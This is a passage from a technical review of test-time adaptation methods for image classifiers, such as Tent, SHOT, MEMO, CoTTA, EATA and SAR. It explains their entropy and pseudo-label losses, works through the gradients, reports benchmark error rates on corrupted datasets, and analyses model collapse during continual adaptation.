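Later work was mostly a search for a better task than rotation. *TTT++* (2021) used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to other images. According to Xiao and Snoek, it also aligned the distribution of test-time features with that of training features, to keep the network from overfitting to the auxiliary task. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that TTT++ assumes access to a whole set of test images from the same distribution, so it solves an easier problem than adapting to one image.

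Gandelsman and colleagues returned to the single-image setting with masked autoencoders. A masked autoencoder divides an image into patches, hides most of them and learns to reconstruct the hidden ones. At test time, the method takes 20 gradient steps to improve its reconstruction of the test image, repeatedly hiding a random 75% of the patches. It then classifies the image and resets the network. Reconstruction can be used as a training task on nearly every photograph, whatever its orientation. To compare it with rotation prediction, they picked five ImageNet classes that look much the same after rotation, usually because the objects are photographed from above. Training on reconstruction increased the number of correct classifications in these classes, while training on rotations reduced it.

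Gandelsman and colleagues also changed how the classifier is trained. They took an existing encoder that other researchers had trained only on reconstruction, froze it and trained a separate classifier on its features. If they had fine-tuned the encoder for classification, as is more usual, reconstruction at test time would have erased features the classifier relied on.

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, average accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.3%, with improvements on every corruption. Part of the gain makes up for the frozen encoder, since a fine-tuned network reached about 34% without adaptation. The remaining gain of about nine points is still large for a method that adapts to one image at a time. Accuracy on ImageNet-A also rose, from 15.3% to 21.3%. Replacing batch statistics had not improved accuracy on that dataset, although it was tested on a much weaker network. The encoder was a vision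 transformer, which normalises each image separately and therefore has no batch statistics to replace.

Gandelsman and colleagues also offered a different theory, based on the trade-off between bias and variance. A fixed model is biased, because its training data do not represent the corrupted images. A model trained afresh on one test image would avoid the bias but would depend far too much on the accidents of that image. They studied a linear version of the problem, in which the model summarises the training data by their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the corruption rotates every input vector in an unknown way. For a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$, the adapted model uses the mixture

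$$M(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\, \tilde{x}\tilde{x}^{\top}$$

and predicts from its leading direction. They proved that some $\alpha$ above zero gives a lower average error than $\alpha = 0$, which is the fixed model. The mixture resembles the one that Schneider and colleagues used for means and variances, with $\alpha$ in the role of $n/(N+n)$. Unlike the gradient theorem, this result names a specific task that helps. It covers only linear models and one family of corruptions, however, and it does not tell a user which $\alpha$ to choose.

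By late 2024, researchers had extended this approach to many other auxiliary tasks. Xiao and Snoek's survey lists methods that distinguish noisy features from clean ones, use feedback from a generative model, or reconstruct three-dimensional shapes. Some researchers used meta-learning, which trains the network so that a later update on the auxiliary task will improve the main one. The survey also describes a drawback of the approach, which is that it requires designing an auxiliary task that fits the main one and training on both. Tent, Wang and colleagues' method, avoids this by minimising the entropy of the classifier's own predictions, and it takes its normalisation statistics from the test batch.

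## Adapting by minimising prediction entropy, from 2020

Tent combines the two earlier approaches, using statistics from the test images and taking gradient steps while the model is in use. Because its loss is the entropy of the classifier's predictions, it works on a classifier that someone else trained in the usual way. Pseudo-labelling, SHOT and MEMO also learn from the classifier's predictions but use different losses.

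### How Tent updates a model

Before the test stream begins, Tent discards the source model's normalisation statistics. It also freezes every parameter except the affine parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the normalisation layers. In the procedure of Wang and colleagues, each batch of test images then goes through four steps:

1. The batch passes through the network. At each normalisation layer, Tent computes every channel's mean and variance over the batch and standardises the channel with them.
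2. The network outputs class probabilities, which serve as its predictions for the batch.
3. Tent averages the entropy of these predictions and computes the gradient of the average with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
4. It takes one gradient step that lowers the average entropy and keeps the new values for the next batch.

For a batch of $n$ images, with $p_{ik}$ the probability of class $k$ for image $i$, the loss is

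$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik} \log p_{ik} .$$

In the earlier example of the foggy dog, new statistics returned one channel's output to 2, with $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If a stronger response in that channel makes the predictions for foggy images more certain, Tent might raise $\gamma$ to 1.6. In the next batch, a dog with the same standardised value would produce 2.1.

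The model predicts on each batch before updating on it, so a batch benefits only from the updates made on earlier batches. Running the network a second time would remove this delay but take more computation. Wang and colleagues call the version above online. They also tested an offline version, which first updates the model on the test images and then classifies all of them with the adapted parameters.

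### Why entropy, and why so few parameters

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because of two observations on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. Predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the classification loss. They concluded that certainty could be used in place of labels. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says the method is simple and needs little computation, but notes that it assumes confident predictions on the new data are usually correct.

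These observations describe a fixed model, and they don't guarantee that making a model more confident will make it more accurate. A network that labelled every image "dog" with certainty would have zero entropy. Wang and colleagues noted that the loss for a single image has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the leading class. They therefore optimise over a batch, updating only parameters that all its images share. This makes a trivial solution harder to reach, but the model can still collapse over long streams.

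Measurements after adaptation only modestly support the entropy objective. Entropy and loss both fell in most of the results on CIFAR-100-C, but the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.22. The size of the fall in entropy therefore only weakly predicts how much the classifier has improved.

The affine parameters make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Without the training data, the source model's parameters are the only remaining record of what it learned, and Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid overwriting it with an unreliable signal. They also expected optimising all the parameters to be too slow and too sensitive. In their experiments, updating every parameter never improved on the unadapted model. Updating only the last layer improved accuracy at first but reduced it as optimisation continued.

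However, updating more parameters sometimes works better. On VisDA-C, a benchmark for adapting from rendered 3D models to photographs, the source model had an error of 56.1%. Tent lowered it to 45.6%, and updating every layer except the final classifier lowered it to 39.6%. Restricting updates to affine parameters made adaptation more stable on corruptions, but it limited how far the model could adjust to this larger shift.

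### The gradient of entropy

The effect of a step is easiest to see in the logits. Raising one logit $z_k$ changes every probability, because they must still sum to one:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k),$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. *STAG* (2024), which presents an adaptation method that uses entropy gradients, starts its derivation from this formula, as does *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026). The derivative of $-p_j \log p_j$ with respect to $p_j$ is $-(\log p_j + 1)$, so the chain rule gives

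$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k)(\log p_j + 1)
= -p_k(\log p_k + 1) + p_k \sum_j p_j(\log p_j + 1).$$

The last sum equals $1 - H$, because the probabilities sum to one and $\sum_j p_j \log p_j = -H$. Substituting it leaves

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + H).$$

Suppose a photograph taken in fog gets probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for horse. Its entropy is about 0.898, and the gradients are

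$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{dog:}\quad & -0.6\,(-0.511 + 0.898) \approx -0.232,\\
\text{cat:}\quad & -0.3\,(-1.204 + 0.898) \approx +0.092,\\
\text{horse:}\quad & -0.1\,(-2.303 + 0.898) \approx +0.140.
\end{aligned}
$$

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit for dog rises and the other two fall. A step of size 1 taken directly on the logits would change the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08 and lower the entropy to 0.81.

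The leading class always gains in this way, unless all classes with nonzero probability are tied. Entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log p_k$, weighted by the probabilities, and $-\log p_k$ is smallest for the leading class. So $\log p_k + H$ is positive for that class, and the step raises its logit by at least as much as any other. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, which assumes that the other probabilities fall when the largest one rises.

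The formula contains only predicted probabilities and no information about whether the leading class is right, so the step above is the same whether the photograph shows a dog, a cat or even a fox. In supervised training, the gradient of the usual classification loss in logit $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for the others. If the photograph shows a dog, that gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and its inner product with the entropy gradient is about +0.13. If it shows a cat, the gradient is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and the inner product is about −0.19. A small step that reduces the entropy therefore lowers the classification loss for the dog and raises it for the cat, by the reasoning that Sun and colleagues applied to the rotation task.

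A step on one image's logits also cannot change which class scores highest. Tent can correct mistakes only because it changes parameters that affect many images. If most of the confident predictions in a batch are right, the adjustments that sharpen them may also move a misclassified dog to the correct side of the boundary. Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. When they adapted the model on a separate, larger set of corrupted images, its error on the CIFAR-100-C test images was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% after adaptation on the test images themselves. When the two sets were the same size, the difference was less than 0.1 points. The model had therefore learned an adjustment for the corruption that also worked on images it had not adapted to.

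### Tent's results

The table gives Wang and colleagues' error rates. The CIFAR results are for severity 5 and offline adaptation, while the ImageNet-C result averages all five severities and uses online adaptation.

| Test images | Unadapted | New statistics alone | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet-C | – | 49.9% | 44.0% |

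Tent reduced error on CIFAR-10-C by 26.5 points compared with the unadapted model. New normalisation statistics account for 23.5 of those points, and entropy minimisation for the other three. Entropy minimisation contributes more on the harder datasets, 5.3 points on CIFAR-100-C and 5.9 on ImageNet-C. The offline version lowered the ImageNet-C error further, to 42.3%. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error was 14.3%, compared with 17.5% for test-time training with rotations.

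A network trained with adversarial noise to resist corruption misclassified 50.2% of ImageNet-C. Adding images in altered styles to that training lowered the error to 47.4%, still above Tent's 44.0%. Tent did better than adversarial noise training on every type of corruption except noise, which this training targets. However, Tent could adapt to a shuffled stream of images with the same corruption, while the robustly trained networks classified each image with fixed parameters.

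Entropy minimisation also changed the network's features differently from new normalisation statistics. Wang and colleagues compared the network's features on noisy images with its features on clean ones. New statistics brought the two closer together. Tent moved the noisy-image features further from the clean ones but closer to those of a model optimised with the true labels of the noisy images. So Tent finds a representation that suits the classification task rather than simply undoing the corruption's effect on the features.

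Tent failed most clearly on a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested on house numbers (SVHN), where it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A domain adaptation method that trained on both sets together reached 38.7%. In the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwritten digits, one pass of offline adaptation lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

The high starting error may explain the failure, since the leading class was wrong for about seven images in ten and minimising entropy would usually reinforce a mistake. But a high starting error does not always lead to failure. On CIFAR-100-C the unadapted model was wrong almost as often, and Tent still cut its error by nearly 30 points. There, new statistics alone made most of the predictions correct, which gave the gradient steps a much better signal.

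### Pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labelling is an older way of learning from a model's own predictions. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, describe it with two copies of the model, a teacher with probabilities $p^t$ and a student with probabilities $p^s$. The teacher labels the test images, and the student trains on the labels. The three losses for an image are

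$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hard pseudo-label:}\quad & -\log p^s_c, \quad c = \arg\max_k p^t_k,\\
\text{soft pseudo-label:}\quad & -\sum_k p^t_k \log p^s_k,\\
\text{entropy:}\quad & -\sum_k p^s_k \log p^s_k .
\end{aligned}
$$

If a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for dog and 0.3 and 0.1 for two other classes, a hard pseudo-label treats it as certainly a dog, while a soft one keeps all three probabilities as the target. Entropy minimisation uses the same formula as soft pseudo-labelling but has no separate teacher, so the target changes with the prediction. With a fixed soft target, the gradient in logit $k$ is $p^s_k - p^t_k$, the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is zero when the two agree. In entropy minimisation they always agree, so the gradient comes entirely from the change in the target.

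In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10-C, pseudo-labelling had an error of 15.7%, compared with 17.3% for new statistics alone and 14.3% for Tent. Their pseudo-labelling used only predictions above a confidence threshold. Thresholds remove some bad labels, but Rusak and colleagues caution that they can also discard much of the data, which by itself lowers performance.

The losses also differ in which images have the most influence. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, compared the size of the gradient in the leading class's logit. For two classes, the formulas give these values:

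| Probability of leading class | Entropy | Hard pseudo-label | Hard likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |

Hard pseudo-labels give the most influence to the images about which the model is least certain. Entropy avoids this, but its gradient peaks at a probability of about 0.82 and vanishes as the probability approaches 1. Mummadi and colleagues see this as a flaw, because the most confident predictions should provide the most trustworthy signal, and late in adaptation many predictions are already above 0.82. The last column shows one of their replacements,

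$$L = -\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c},$$

where $c$ is the leading class. Its gradient in the leading logit has the same size at every level of confidence. They report better accuracy than earlier methods, particularly at high severities. The new loss has no lower limit, however, so the network's design must keep its logits from growing indefinitely.

Rusak and colleagues designed robust pseudo-labelling to limit the effect of wrong labels. It uses the loss $(1 - p_c^q)/q$, where $p_c$ is the student's probability for the class $c$ chosen by the teacher, and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to that class's logit is the ordinary pseudo-label gradient multiplied by $p_c^q$, so a label has less effect when the student assigns it a low probability. As $q$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the ordinary pseudo-label loss. On datasets of ImageNet's size, this method consistently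 did better than entropy minimisation. Rusak and colleagues also found that learning from a model's own predictions helped across different architectures and pretraining methods.

Even so, all these losses rely on the model's own predictions. Xiao and Snoek regard pseudo-labels as more explicit and easier to refine than an entropy loss, but note that inaccurate predictions can cause errors to accumulate with either. Later work on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, shows the same dependence. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) found that corruption makes CLIP's representations of different classes more alike. Across 76 clean and corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, the variance between the classes' average representations correlated with accuracy at 0.98.

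Mint groups images by pseudo-label and updates only the parameters of the normalisation layers to increase the variance between groups. Bao and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model with two classes, such an update strengthens the features relevant to the classes. The proof requires that the pseudo-labels depend more on those features than on irrelevant features or noise.

### SHOT and the marginal-entropy term

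*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) appeared a few months before Tent and combined entropy minimisation with a term that discourages the model from assigning every image to the same class. Its method, SHOT, belongs to source-free domain adaptation and can make up to 15 passes over the target set. SHOT freezes the final classifier and trains the layers that extract features, aiming to make new images produce features the old classifier can recognise.

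SHOT's information-maximisation loss asks for predictions that are certain for each image but varied over the whole set. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of the predicted probabilities over all $n$ images, the loss is

$$L_{\text{IM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) - H(\bar{p}).$$

The first term is the mean entropy, the quantity that Tent minimises. The second contains the marginal entropy $H(\bar{p})$, which is high when the predictions as a whole are spread evenly over the classes. Because the second term has a minus sign, minimising the loss raises the marginal entropy.

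Three photographs, one each of a dog, a cat and a horse, show why this counters collapse:

| Predictions for the three images | Mean entropy | Marginal entropy | SHOT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class equally likely for each image | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| "Dog" for all three, with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A different class for each image, with certainty | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

Mean entropy alone gives the second and third rows the same perfect score. With the marginal term, labelling every image "dog" scores no better than complete uncertainty, and only varied predictions reach the minimum. But the marginal term controls only how often each class appears, so the third row would have the same loss if the model called the dog a cat, the cat a horse and the horse a dog.

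Liang and colleagues therefore added pseudo-labels based on the structure of the new data. For each class, they compute a centroid, which is the average of all the images' feature vectors, weighted by each image's predicted probability of belonging to that class. They label each image by its nearest centroid, recompute the centroids from these labels, and then relabel the images. An image that the classifier slightly favours as a cat can then be labelled a dog if its features lie closer to the dog centroid.

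Removing parts of the loss showed how much each contributed to accuracy. Office, the dataset used to test AdaBN, has 31 object classes, and Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and photographs.

| Loss used for adaptation | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Mean entropy only | 83.5% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Mean entropy and marginal entropy | 87.3% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
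| Both terms and centroid pseudo-labels | 88.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |

Minimising entropy alone improved accuracy on two datasets and reduced it on Office-Home. With the marginal term, accuracy rose on all three, and on Office-Home it was 15 points higher than with entropy alone. The centroid pseudo-labels added another one to three points. These experiments don't measure how much Tent would gain from the same term, because SHOT changes many more parameters over many more steps, so it has more chances to reach a trivial solution.

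The marginal term also introduces an assumption about how common each class is. If a camera in a kennel sends the classifier only images of dogs, a loss that rewards an even spread of predictions pushes some of them towards "cat" and "horse". Mummadi and colleagues make the assumption explicit by matching the average prediction to a chosen class distribution, which may be uniform, but this helps only if someone knows the right distribution.

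A batch of 64 images is also too small to cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so Mummadi and colleagues keep a running average of the predictions, in which the current batch has a weight of 0.1 and the previous average 0.9. The term can then be used on a stream, where SHOT's average over the whole target set is not available.

### MEMO and copies of one image

Neither Tent nor SHOT suits a system that has to classify a single image on its own. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts entropy minimisation to this case by replacing the batch with randomly altered copies of the image. It averages the predicted probabilities over the copies and takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original image with the updated model and resets the model before the next image. The step changes all the parameters, but the reset makes this less risky.

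For $B$ copies with predictions $p_1, \ldots, p_B$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MEMO}} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b\right).$$

This differs from averaging the entropies of the separate predictions. Suppose one copy of the foggy dog gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for dog, cat and horse, and another gets 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.39, so their mean entropy is also 0.39, which suggests little need for change. The averaged prediction is 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.86. Making the two predictions agree or making each one more confident would lower this value, but it reaches zero only when both copies get the same fully confident prediction.

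SHOT maximises marginal entropy because it averages predictions over different images, which should belong to a variety of classes. MEMO instead minimises it because it averages over copies of one image, which all have the same correct label.

Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with Tent on a ResNet-50 and on a small vision transformer designed for robustness. The table gives mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C and, for the transformer, ordinary error on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs. Lower is better in every column.

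| Method | Images used at once | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Transformer, ImageNet-C | Transformer, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.7% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| New statistics from one image | 1 | 71.4% | 48.0% | 74.4% |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9% | 40.6% | 69.8% |
| New statistics from a batch | 256 | 61.6% | 44.3% | 78.3% |
| Tent, online | 64 | 54.4% | 46.8% | 82.1% |

For the ResNet-50, most of MEMO's gain came from single-image normalisation statistics, and Tent did far better than MEMO because it could learn from the whole stream. When Zhang and colleagues reset Tent after every batch, its mCE rose from 54.4% to 64.7%. For the transformer, MEMO did better than Tent on corrupted images. On ImageNet-A, whose images share no common corruption, MEMO lowered the transformer's error, while Tent raised it.

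Requiring the copies to agree contributed only a small part of MEMO's benefit. When Zhang and colleagues minimised the mean entropy of the separate predictions instead, the transformer's mCE was 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the full method. MEMO is also slow, taking about 0.97 seconds per image on a ResNet-50 with 64 copies, compared with 0.03 seconds for computing new statistics from a single image. Using four copies cut MEMO's time to 0.10 seconds.

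The reset was also important, because in preliminary tests without it MEMO tended to give every image the same label with maximum confidence. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) reports the same failure in both MEMO and Tent on noisy CIFAR-10 images when the methods updated on one image at a time and kept the changes.

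## Collapse over long test streams and the remedies tried since 2022

Most results for Tent come from episodic adaptation, in which researchers reset the model to its source parameters before each new corruption. This requires knowing when the corruption changes, and a car driving from fog into rain gets no such signal. In continual adaptation, the model keeps learning from the test stream without resets.

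In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran Tent in this way through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C at severity 5. Its error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, to 90.4% on the last, JPEG compression. Without adaptation, the source model misclassified only 41.2% of the JPEG-compressed images, so that corruption was not unusually hard. Tent's error averaged 60.9% over the whole sequence, compared with 46.4% for the source model and 35.4% for updating the normalisation statistics without any learning.

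*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), separates two causes of such decline. One is error accumulation, in which early mistakes distort the updates and cause more mistakes. The other is forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before deployment. Ordinary continual learning often counters forgetting by replaying old training examples, but test-time adaptation has no access to them.

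### How mistakes reinforce themselves

A classifier with two classes, dog and cat, is enough to show the feedback. Let $z$ be the dog logit minus the cat logit, and let $p$ be the probability of "dog". The gradient of the entropy is then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p),$$

so a descent step again favours whichever class leads.

Suppose adaptation can change only a shift $b$, added to $z$ for every image. Two dogs and two cats photographed in fog have $z$ values of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, so the classifier has mistaken one cat for a dog. The average push towards "dog", which is the mean of $z\,p(1-p)$ over the four images, is 0.08, so descent raises $b$. When $b$ reaches 1, the values are 3, 2, 1.5 and 0. The push has grown to 0.14, and the second cat is on the boundary. Any further increase makes the classifier label all four images "dog". The push then fades, to 0.03 at $b = 5$, because the predictions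 are nearly certain and little entropy is left to remove, but the loss has no term that would restore the correct label for the cats.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, observed a similar progression in a real network. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, using images with Gaussian noise in shuffled order. At severity 5, the model gradually came to predict a single class for every image. As this began, the gradient norm rose suddenly, then fell almost to zero. At severity 3, the gradient norm stayed in a stable range and the model did not collapse.

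Niu and colleagues conclude that some noisy images produce large gradients that push the model into collapse. The timing of these gradients doesn't prove this on its own, because the gradient also grows and then vanishes in the two-class example, where no single image is exceptional. Their later experiments provide better evidence, since removing the suspected images from the updates reduced collapse.

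The size of the weights gives no early warning of collapse either. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) analysed a small model with one batch normalisation layer and one linear layer. Depending on the properties of the noise, minimising entropy either brought the model to a stable high accuracy or raised its accuracy briefly before it collapsed. The analysis predicts that the weights keep growing during adaptation. They also grew in a real network, but exploded only after accuracy had collapsed.

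### From better clusters to displaced ones

Minimising entropy helps a model at first, even if it eventually ruins it. The original reason for Tent was that confident predictions are more often correct. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested how much Tent depends on those correct predictions. They took a set of ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 and removed the 45% that the source model classified correctly. They then adapted the model on the remainder and measured its accuracy on separate images.

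Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed nothing. Even after they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, it rose by 7.9 points. So Tent can learn a useful adjustment for a corruption from images the model initially misclassifies.

Press and colleagues looked for the explanation in the embeddings, the feature vectors passed to the network's final classifier. They adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent for 50,000 steps on images from three collections of corruptions and took two measurements. The first was the silhouette score, which is high when the embeddings form tight, well-separated clusters. The second was the "shift distance". To compute it, they matched each cluster centre to a class and averaged the distances between the centres and their classes' mean embeddings on clean ImageNet images. They used 16 broad classes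 to keep the clusters distinct.

They found two phases. In the first, accuracy rises, the test embeddings form tighter clusters, and the clusters stay close to the clean classes. The change in silhouette score correlated with the change in accuracy at 0.70. In the second, the clusters usually keep getting tighter but drift away from the clean classes, so accuracy falls. In this phase, the change in shift distance correlated with the change in accuracy at −0.79.

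The classifier's boundaries stay where training put them, so a tight cluster of dog images is misclassified once it has moved into another class's region. This account describes the course of the failure more than its trigger, since the length of the first phase varied between datasets. A deployed system also can't normally measure the shift distance, because it has no clean images grouped by class to compare with.

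### Biased predictions before adaptation

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, argue that the failure starts before adaptation. In their account, a covariate shift can push the cluster of one class across the fixed boundary into the region of another, so the source model already predicts some classes too often, which they call "prediction bias". Minimising entropy then tightens the merged cluster on the wrong side of the boundary.

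Much of their evidence comes from images of breast tissue. The hospitals use different scanners and stains, which causes a covariate shift when a model trained at one hospital is used at another. The table shows how often the model predicted one class before and after entropy minimisation.

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 2 to hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
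| Tissue, hospital 2 to hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

In the fourth case, the source model classified a quarter of all foggy images as geysers, presumably because fog looks like their steam. After adaptation, it classified nearly every image as a geyser.

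Both models that collapsed were strongly biased beforehand, so bias is a plausible warning sign. It can be measured without labels if the expected class frequencies are roughly known, but four cases are too few to show how much bias is too much. Nielen and colleagues call the bias the root cause of collapse and say that entropy minimisation amplifies it, yet in the transfer to hospital 4 it shrank from 13 points to less than 3. Adaptation may therefore reduce a moderate bias but amplify a large one.

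### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and restored weights

CoTTA, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed for continual adaptation, tries to improve the pseudo-labels and to keep some of the source model in place. It uses a teacher and a student, as in other pseudo-labelling, and the teacher also makes the final predictions. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. The source model's confidence on an image serves as a rough measure of how far the image has shifted. If the confidence is above a threshold, the teacher's prediction on the image becomes the soft pseudo-label. Otherwise CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over altered copies of the image, 32 of them in the CIFAR experiments.
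2. The student takes a gradient step on the soft pseudo-label loss.
3. The teacher's parameters $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's parameters $\theta$:
$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta .$$
4. CoTTA picks a small random share of the student's weights and returns them to their source values:
$$W \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M) \odot W .$$

In the last formula, $W_0$ is the source weights, $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication, and each element of the mask $M$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues set $p = 0.01$, so each weight is restored about once every 100 steps on average, and the chance that it goes 100 steps without being restored is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Continually restoring weights to their source values lets CoTTA update every parameter, whereas Tent updates only the affine ones.

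On the sequence of 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, without resets, the parts contributed as follows:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% |
| New statistics alone | 20.4% |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7% |
| Tent, reset at each new corruption | 18.6% |
| Averaged teacher | 18.3% |
| Averaged teacher and altered copies | 17.4% |
| Full CoTTA | 16.2% |

On CIFAR-100-C, where Tent's error had climbed to 90%, CoTTA's error averaged 32.5%. Over ten different orders of the ImageNet-C corruptions, CoTTA's error averaged 63.0%, compared with 66.5% for Tent and 72.1% for recomputing the normalization statistics alone. CoTTA also remained stable on a more realistic task, labeling every pixel of a street scene. The stream went through fog, night, rain and snow ten times, with 400 images of each. Tent's overlap score in fog fell from 69.0% in the first round to 61.8%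 in the tenth, while CoTTA's stayed at about 70.9%.

### EATA: fewer updates and protected weights

EATA leaves Tent's loss in place but chooses which images may contribute to it. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that updating on low-entropy images helped a model most and that updating on very uncertain ones could hurt it. Their first filter gives an image with entropy $E$ the weight

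$$S_{\text{ent}} = \begin{cases} e^{\,E_0 - E} & \text{if } E < E_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $E_0$ is 40% of the highest possible entropy, or $0.4 \ln K$ for $K$ classes, which is 2.76 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 contributes nothing.

The second filter removes redundant images, whose gradients would resemble those of images already used. EATA keeps a running average $m$ of the model's predictions and excludes an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and $m$ reaches a threshold, 0.05 for ImageNet. The filter can also limit updates from a dominant class. If $m$ is spread almost evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.03 to it and passes. Once the predicted class's share of $m$ rises from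 0.1% to about 0.16%, the similarity reaches 0.05 and EATA excludes further fully confident predictions of that class.

To limit forgetting, EATA adds a penalty on changes to important parameters. The full loss is

$$S_{\text{ent}}\,S_{\text{div}}\,E + \beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2 ,$$

where $S_{\text{div}}$ is 1 for images that pass the second filter and 0 for the rest, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\theta_i^0$ is the source value of parameter $\theta_i$. The importance $\omega_i$ comes from a small set of unlabelled images that resemble the training data. The source model gives each of them a pseudo-label, and $\omega_i$ is the average squared gradient of the classification loss with respect to $\theta_i$. Changing a parameter with a large $\omega_i$ would strongly affect predictions on ordinary images, so the penalty holds it close to its old value.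 Niu and colleagues used 2,000 such images and found 500 sufficient for ImageNet-C.

With a reset before each corruption, a ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C at severity 5 was 57.4% with Tent and 52.2% with EATA. Without resets, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly towards zero after the first three corruptions, while EATA's average error was 52.0% and its accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level.

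Most of the gain over Tent in ordinary adaptation comes from the entropy filter. On Gaussian noise, it lowered the error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and adding the redundancy filter lowered it only to 65.0%. The redundancy filter mainly saves computation, reducing the number of images used for gradients from 26,694 to 19,121 out of 50,000. Running time fell proportionally less, from 113 seconds with Tent to 102.

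*The Entropy Enigma* found that Tent kept most of its benefit without the images the model handled best, which seems to conflict with the success of the entropy filter. Both results can hold if most images with a given corruption carry some usable information about it, while the most uncertain ones add noise that can do harm. Still, the results weaken the simple explanation that the filter works by selecting correct predictions.

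### SAR: flat regions of the loss

Niu and colleagues introduced SAR in 2023 to address three conditions in which Tent often failed: batches that mix corruptions, batches of a single image, and streams sorted by class. All three make batch statistics unreliable. On a stream sorted by class, for example, the mean of a channel reflects the current class as well as the corruption. On such streams, a batch-normalised ResNet-50 averaged 2.1% accuracy with Tent and 18.0% without adaptation.

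SAR therefore uses networks with group or layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image. These networks are more stable but can still collapse, so SAR adds three safeguards. The first is an entropy filter that uses EATA's threshold but not its weighting. Niu and colleagues would have preferred to exclude images with large gradients directly, but gradient size varies between networks and corruptions. Entropy has a fixed range, so one threshold is easier to reuse.

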